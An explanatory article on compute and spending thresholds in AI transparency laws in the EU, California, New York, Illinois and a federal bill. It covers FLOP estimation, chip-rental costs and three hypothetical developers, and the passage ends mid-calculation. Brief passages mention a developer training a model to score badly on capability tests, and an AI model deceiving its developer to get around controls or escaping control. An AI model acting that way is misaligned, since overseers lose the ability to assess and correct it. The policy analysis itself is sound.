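# Compute and spending thresholds for AI transparency duties, and what they miss

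## What is being counted, and why size became a trigger

Since 2023, governments have begun to require some AI developers to disclose how they test their models, what risks they have found and what has gone wrong. Several of these laws cover only the largest developers, usually defined by the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and laws in California, New York and Illinois set one at 10^26. Some rules also set a threshold for the developer's spending or annual revenue.

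Critics of such thresholds make two complaints. They argue that a flaw can enter a model, its training data or its developer's working habits well before the developer is big enough to have disclosure duties. They also argue that a model can be capable enough to worry about and still fall below the threshold. The strength of each complaint depends partly on what the threshold measures and what its defenders have claimed it can do.

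### The models and the paperwork

The laws concern foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and the developer or other firms can then adapt it to many tasks. The model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run data through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Most of this work happens in pre-training, a long first stage on a large and varied dataset, which gives the model its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples, rewarding the answers that people prefer, or teaching it to use tools.

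A transparency duty is an obligation to publish, document or report information about a model, its risks or its incidents. It comes in a few standard forms. A published framework sets out how a company assesses and responds to severe risks across all its models. A model report describes a single model's abilities and the tests it went through. Technical documentation is a more detailed file on design, data and training, which the developer keeps for regulators or passes to firms that build on the model. An incident report notifies an authority of something that has already gone wrong. The EU also requires early notice. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and must submit its compute estimate and the method behind it.

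### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Institute for Law and AI) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Using slower chips or a longer schedule doesn't change the total, so a developer can't get below a threshold that way.

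Nobody has to tally the operations one by one. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which requires about twice as many operations, or 4. Kaplan and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of predicting how models improve with size, uses the same factor of 6 in its own count.

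The European Commission's guidelines contain a worked case, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. A model has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 3.3 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That falls a little short of 10^23, the much lower figure that the Commission uses as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which under the formula means about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

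Kaplan and colleagues' simple formula leaves out some operations that depend on how much text the model reads at once. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes them for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model and gets totals 12%, 13% and 20% higher, with the largest gap for the largest model. An error of that size doesn't matter for most models, because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart and few training runs land close to one. But if a developer plans a run just under a threshold, the choice of formula could determine whether the law applies.

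Many large models are "mixtures of experts", built from numerous sub-networks of which only a few work on any given token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) counts only the active parameters for such models and finds that 6ND then stays close to a fuller calculation. Under this method, a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token counts as a 50-billion-parameter model. Its developer can train it on twenty times as much data as a conventional trillion-parameter model before the two reach the same compute estimate.

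The total also depends on which operations are counted. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows that the arithmetic extends easily to post-training. Fine-tuning takes 6 operations per parameter per token, as before. In reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training strengthens the better ones, the paper counts one forward pass to write the answer, one for a reference model to score it, and a full training step, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter per token.

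Whether a regulator *should* count these operations is a harder question, and expert advice on it has changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be a nuisance. They also acknowledged that post-training, which they proposed to leave out, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A year later Heim co-wrote a study for the Commission's research service. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put around 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model into post-training, a shift that Heim and his co-authors say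 they would probably not have foreseen a year before.

### From operations to dollars

Developers think about a training run in terms of chips and rent. If an Nvidia H100, a chip that many firms rent for training, sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour.

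Two dollars was the going rate for renting an H100 in January 2026, but it is now too low. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data that show rents rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. The table gives both.

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
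|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $139,000 | $208,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million |

The right-hand column is probably near the top of the range. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts because most rentals last six months or more and posted prices lag behind those deals. Its H100 price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a 35% rise since January, which would bring a $2 starting price to $2.70.

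The assumed chip speed may also be a little low. Another of the Commission's worked examples, also reported by PPC Land, equates 370,000 H100-hours with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, which would lower every price in the table by about 18%. A run of 10^26 operations costs between $134 million, using the March contract price and the faster chip speed, and $208 million, using the August price and the slower speed.

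In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the same run would cost $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called rather optimistic, and their total implies that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 operations per second. Like the figures in the table, theirs covers only the computing for the final large run, not salaries, abandoned experiments or later fine-tuning.

The number of operations a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. They expected this to continue and worried that a fixed compute threshold would gradually cover smaller firms. But for anyone renting H100s in 2026, compute has become more expensive. Newer chips do more work per hour and may restore the old trend, but it would be unwise to treat a threshold in FLOP as a stable sum of money.

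### Why regulators settled on compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations. The EU's followed in 2024. The officials who wrote these rules wanted to identify, before release, the models that might cause harm on a large scale, but nobody yet knew at that stage what the models could do.

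*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why testing a model's capabilities is a poor way to decide whether a law applies. The tests need a trained model, so a developer cannot know in advance whether it will be covered. Evaluators have no agreed method, and two of them may reach different conclusions about the same model. Thorough testing is also expensive for a small company, and a developer could train a model to score badly on the relevant tests. Compute has these problems to a lesser degree or not at all. A developer can calculate it from the training plan, and has every reason to do so accurately when tens of millions of dollars are at stake. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that it will exceed a threshold. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, because cloud companies already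 bill by the chip-hour and can do so without seeing the model or its data.

Cheating is also difficult, because a developer that cuts its training compute but uses the same methods gets a weaker model. This follows from what researchers call scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. Heim and Koessler concede that better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, but they class this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion, and expect it to be gradual.

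The most important political consideration was probably the exemption of smaller developers. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts start-ups, universities and individual researchers without anyone having to define them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2017 and that more than 200 had by the time it was published. A threshold at that level would burden regulators as much as developers. Other fields of law use crude size tests in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, regardless of their content.

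Compute is still not a good measure of danger, as its advocates acknowledge. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, which makes compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". For example, capabilities can change suddenly without any sign in the prediction error beforehand, as when early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but that is the kind of scoring that matters for many purposes.

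The link between capability and harm is even weaker, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to search for the most toxic compounds it could find, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

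In a 2024 paper, Hooker cited weaknesses like these as grounds for doubting the whole approach and warned that the thresholds would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who discuss the paper, reply that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that decisions about safeguards should rest on better evidence. This reply is reasonable, but it is less convincing for the models that the filter removes, because those never get the closer look.

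Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the compute filter with two other kinds of threshold. A capability threshold requires a company to add safeguards before going further if its model can do a specified thing, such as give real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold is preferable in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to apply one with confidence. Capabilities are easier to assess than risk, and compute is easier than either. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using each kind of threshold for a different purpose, and they warn against using compute to decide whether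 a risky activity may go ahead.

Heim and Koessler also offer a rule of thumb that the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be. They use it to defend high thresholds for demanding duties, but it also seems to support a lower threshold for transparency duties than for mandatory safeguards. Documenting how a model was developed and reporting serious incidents are far less burdensome than halting a release. How much lower the threshold could be depends on the regulator's aim. Erben and colleagues think compute works best for finding the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time, and a regulator with that aim leaves smaller models out on purpose. A regulator that wanted to trace where problems begin would have to include them.

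### What "early" can mean

The complaint that thresholds apply too late can mean too late in a training run, in a company's life or in a supply chain.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations crosses a 10^26 threshold when it is a fifth of the way through, and the developer selects and filters the training data before the run begins. A legislature could cover this early stage without changing the threshold. The developer knows the planned total before starting, so the law can attach a duty to the plan instead of waiting for the finished model.

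A young company may train several models at 10^23 or 10^24 operations, each costing between a hundred thousand and about two million dollars at the prices above, before it trains one that a frontier law covers. In that time it settles how it records where its data came from, who can access its models, and whether anyone tests them for unwanted behaviour. Earlier notice of very large runs would not affect any of these decisions. Only a lower threshold or a duty that does not depend on size would do so, and either would give up some of the relief for small developers that made compute attractive as a trigger.

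Developers of large models usually rely on smaller ones, often built by other organisations. They may start from another organisation's pre-trained model or train on text that another model generated. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data towards the large model's total, but this creates no duty for the smaller model's developer. A lower threshold would cover some of these smaller models, but it would not cover a collection of human writing that someone has gathered from the web and released for others to train on, because a dataset has no training compute, however large or widely used it is.

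## Compute thresholds in law and the disclosures they require

The main laws that tie AI disclosure to training compute are the EU AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All four place their duties on the developer of a model, not on whoever assembled its training data. They differ in how large a model must be to be covered, and just as much in what its developer must then disclose. Two American rules that no longer apply explain some of the differences.

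### Two earlier American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about any model that they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training activities, their protections against theft of the model and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The order's drafters evidently thought a specialised model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute. The reports went to officials, not the public. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

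Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models is voluntary. Companies that take part give the government access to their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. The order sets no compute threshold. It leaves the definition of a frontier model to the director of the National Security Agency, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

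California's legislature tried a much stricter approach in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, would have covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The developer would have had to build in a way to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms, and hire an outside auditor every year.

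Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, report that critics disliked the bill's new liability for harm, its shutdown requirement, and its rule that cloud companies check who their customers are. Newsom had a different objection, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. He thought the bill covered all large models regardless of risk, when it should have targeted high-risk models of every size.

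That objection applies to size thresholds in general, yet the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same 10^26 figure while placing a lighter burden on developers. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, so the lighter law could have had a lower one.

### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act sets no compute threshold for its lower tier, general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above 10^23 FLOP is still excluded if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually general.

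The developer of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53:

- It must keep technical documentation, including how it trained the model and on what data, for the Commission's AI Office to request.
- It must give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of its training content.

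A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, needs only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model has systemic risk.

The summary is the only one of these documents that the public is sure to see. Unlike most disclosures in these four laws, it also describes what went into a model. Someone who suspected that a website contained planted material could check whether the site was among a model's main sources. But a summary won't reveal a handful of bad pages in a collection the size of the web.

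The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities are high enough for harm to spread widely across the EU. The developer sends the Commission the two-week notice described earlier, in which it can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose such a risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

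A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's rules for large models. Its safety chapter calls for a framework and a report on each model, much as California's law does, but signatories send these mainly to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where doing so helps manage the risks. So outsiders may learn less from the EU's rules than from California's, even though the EU's are more demanding.

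The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. CSIS counts this power among the main differences between the European and American approaches. The EU regime also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American laws cover only mass casualties and very large property losses.

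These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its scope through a series of definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

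Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report need only include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the forms its output can take, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A reader could not tell from this information whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

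Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

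The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer judges whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased parameters, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. Training data isn't one of the ten. California covers it in a separate law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no compute threshold.

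A large developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside parties were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

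All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would not have to report it unless someone got hurt. However, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, the developer must report it whenever the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed.

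The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they fail to do so. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the penalties the same way and adds that the law's whistleblower protections carry a private right of action. An employee who suffers retaliation can therefore sue even a small frontier developer.

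In the Act's findings, the legislature states its aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. For now, the Act requires no disclosures about models below 10^26 operations. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and this encouragement does not extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

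### What lawmakers removed from SB 53

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes that the bill's supporters accepted to answer its opponents. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. A requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed only a couple of months after legislators had added it. Some kinds of incident became reportable only when they caused actual harm. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and assessments of internal use became confidential.

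Two of the changes directly affect small models. Lawmakers removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, along with the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covered. As a result, a developer below the 10^26 threshold had no duties under the bill, and no official could impose any without a new law.

Raising the revenue threshold reduced what companies between the old and new figures must disclose. Under the earlier draft, a company with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue would have counted as large and had to explain publicly how it managed catastrophic risk. Under the Act, it files the short report, which includes the company's website and the model's release date.

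The whistleblower chapter keeps some of the wider scope, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation model" and not only to frontier models. The law therefore protects an employee who assesses safety risks at a frontier developer and reports such a risk from one of the company's smaller models, but not an employee who does the same at a company with no frontier model.

The amended bill went into print in the week before the hearing, and the committee's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions. They listed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the supporters, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

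### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California finalized SB 53. The two laws at first had different definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York closely into line with California. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

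Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the two laws have the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and require the same subjects in the framework and the same contents in the transparency report. But New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, exempts accredited universities doing academic research, and has no whistleblower provisions.

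New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. New York's reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The state's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

In New York, a large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a registration statement with the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and its main owners, and the company must renew it every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and registered developers share the cost of running the programme. The statements reveal nothing about the models, but they give the regulator a list of the companies it oversees, which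 California does not have.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it uses New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Mondaq, the main new requirement is an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to examine its models' risks and how it addresses them, and must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The duty to publish a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

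The audit requirement that California dropped in September 2025 became law in Illinois ten months later. It matters because a framework is the company's own account of itself. Outside readers cannot check whether the company follows it, but an auditor with access to the company might be able to.

Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations when the Illinois law passed. One summary cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those are right, these laws will cover many more developers without being amended. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering similar bills.

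### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress has a bill that would replace much of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others on 23 July 2026. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), again defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers by money over the previous three years:

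- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists each group's proposed duties. All frontier developers would report incidents and publish transparency reports, including information on risk assessments, which California requires only of large developers. Large developers would publish a framework, register with a new official in the Commerce Department and undergo an annual audit. Very large developers would also have to let a licensed outside organisation continually assess whether their safeguards were good enough. Violations could cost $1 million each per day. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and the summary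 names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. It would count unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or a loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law and probably won't in this Congress. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action by early September beyond the referral to committee on the day the bill was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from later in the autumn, found that none of the federal proposals for mandatory rules had passed. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.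 Democrats will take over both chambers when the new Congress begins, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Adding up the operations

All these thresholds apply to a model's cumulative compute. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the law covers the model. An update could also push a model over the threshold months after its release. New York counts the same way, the federal bill has nearly identical wording, and the EU also uses a cumulative total. Legislators have not followed Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training.

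The EU and California count compute slightly differently. Compute used to generate synthetic data adds to the EU total but isn't on SB 53's list, so a model trained largely on another model's output could have a higher total under the EU rules. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

Cases are harder when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it openly, and a second company then uses 2 × 10^25 to improve it. The result seems to be a frontier model, because California's total includes the original run and therefore exceeds 10^26. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so. On the most natural reading,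 there would be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report anything, though the drafting leaves some room for a court to add the two companies' totals together.

The same wording has a more sensible effect in the common case, where a start-up spends a few thousand dollars adapting a model that is already above 10^26 operations. The start-up does not become a frontier developer, because it has used very little computing power itself.

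SB 1047 treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model. The Commission's guidelines instead treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier then has to document only its changes and the new training data.

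Under the proportional rule, a modifier of a larger model can use more compute before it becomes a provider. The limit is about 7 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 2 × 10^25, but 10^26 for one trained with 3 × 10^26. The latter limit is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The test is only indicative, and the Commission might well object to so large a modification. But the test becomes a less useful guide to which changes are big enough to create a new risk as original models grow.

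### Who can change the number

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. SB 1047 would have let a California state agency reset that bill's compute threshold from 2027.

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the state of the technology. It has to favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify. Compute meets those criteria better than any test of what a model can do. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new statute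 to lower the threshold.

New York's regulator can make rules on how the state's law works in practice, which Gluck contrasts with California's reliance on recommendations. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the department could publish that conclusion but could not lower the compute threshold to cover them.

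### Three imaginary developers

| | EU: general-purpose | EU: systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | 10^25 FLOP, presumed; smaller models by designation | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Duties above it | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | The same, plus notice, testing, risk reduction and security | Short transparency report, incident reports | Short transparency report, incident reports | Short transparency report, incident reports |
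| Further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | None | None | Framework, published risk assessments, internal-use summaries | Framework, published risk assessments, registration | Framework, published risk assessments, annual audit |
| Time to report an incident | No duty | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties through the attorney general |
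| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Signed; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Some of these rules may soon change. A panel that Newsom convened proposed in November 2026, among other things, to cut California's deadline for incident reports to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The three cases below use the laws as they stand and assume that they are all fully in effect and that each developer offers its model in Europe and in all three states.

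The first example is a start-up that trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations, which costs roughly $7 million to $10 million at the prices given earlier. The model's training compute is fifty times the EU's indicative mark for a general-purpose model and half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The start-up has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and, unless it releases the model as open source, document the model. It doesn't have to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents unless the Commission designates the model. The three state laws require nothing of it. That would still be true if it trained a hundred such models, because the thresholds apply to each model separately and not to a developer's total.

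If a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, European law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, and could be fined up to $60 million for failing to comply. In the United States, the same company would have no duties under the three state laws. Its revenue is four times the state threshold, but that threshold matters only for developers that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the company had trained such a model, it would need a framework, but the framework would have to cover only its frontier models and could leave this one out.

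The last developer is a young laboratory with $20 million in revenue and patient investors. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $270 million to $420 million in computing alone. European law treats it almost the same as the richer company, and the maximum fine of €15 million would equal most of a year's revenue. In the American states it is a frontier developer but not a large one, even though its model is nearly seven times the size of the richer company's. It must publish the short transparency report and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It does not need a framework or an auditor, and it does not have to disclose any risk assessments it has made. In California, the laboratory would become a large developer only in the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million, by which time the model might have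 been in use for years.

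## Thresholds set in money: training cost, research spending and revenue

The young laboratory in the last example has only the lighter duties in California because the state's threshold is based on a company's revenue rather than its training spending. A spending threshold could subject it to the heavier duties.

Lawmakers and their advisers have suggested three kinds of monetary threshold. A threshold based on training cost covers expensive models. One based on research spending covers companies with large AI programmes, even if they haven't yet finished a large model. One based on revenue covers companies with established sales, in AI or anything else.

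### The cost of one training run

The vetoed SB 1047 had a $100 million cost test alongside its threshold of 10^26 operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same two figures, but the amended law adopted California's revenue test.

SB 1047 did not originally include the cost condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an amendment added it because critics feared that cheaper computing would bring ever smaller companies under the law. With this condition, if 10^26 operations one day cost $20 million, a start-up could buy them without being covered.

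However, a fixed minimum cost would exempt increasingly capable models over time. The law covers only models that meet both the compute and cost thresholds, and as prices fall, the cost threshold becomes the harder one to meet. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million once renting an H100 costs less than about $1.45 an hour. At 70 cents an hour, a developer could use twice as many operations before the law applied. Better algorithms would also let the developer get more out of each operation.

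Chip rents can also rise. At SemiAnalysis's contract prices and the faster of the two chip speeds used earlier, a training run just over 10^26 operations would have cost about $97 million in October 2025 and $134 million in March 2026. SB 1047 would have covered only the second run, even though the two models could have been identical.

Developers also pay different prices for the same work, since some rent their chips and others own them. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using market prices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill, still describes monetary cost as hard to calibrate across developers. It says training compute may be the best of the cost measures but advises against using it alone.

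SB 1047 would have based its fines on training cost too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a $139 million run, the maximum fines would have been about $14 million and $42 million. A developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a lower maximum fine.

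### What the price of the final run leaves out

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is unusually open about costs. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on any given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters only, the usual formula gives:

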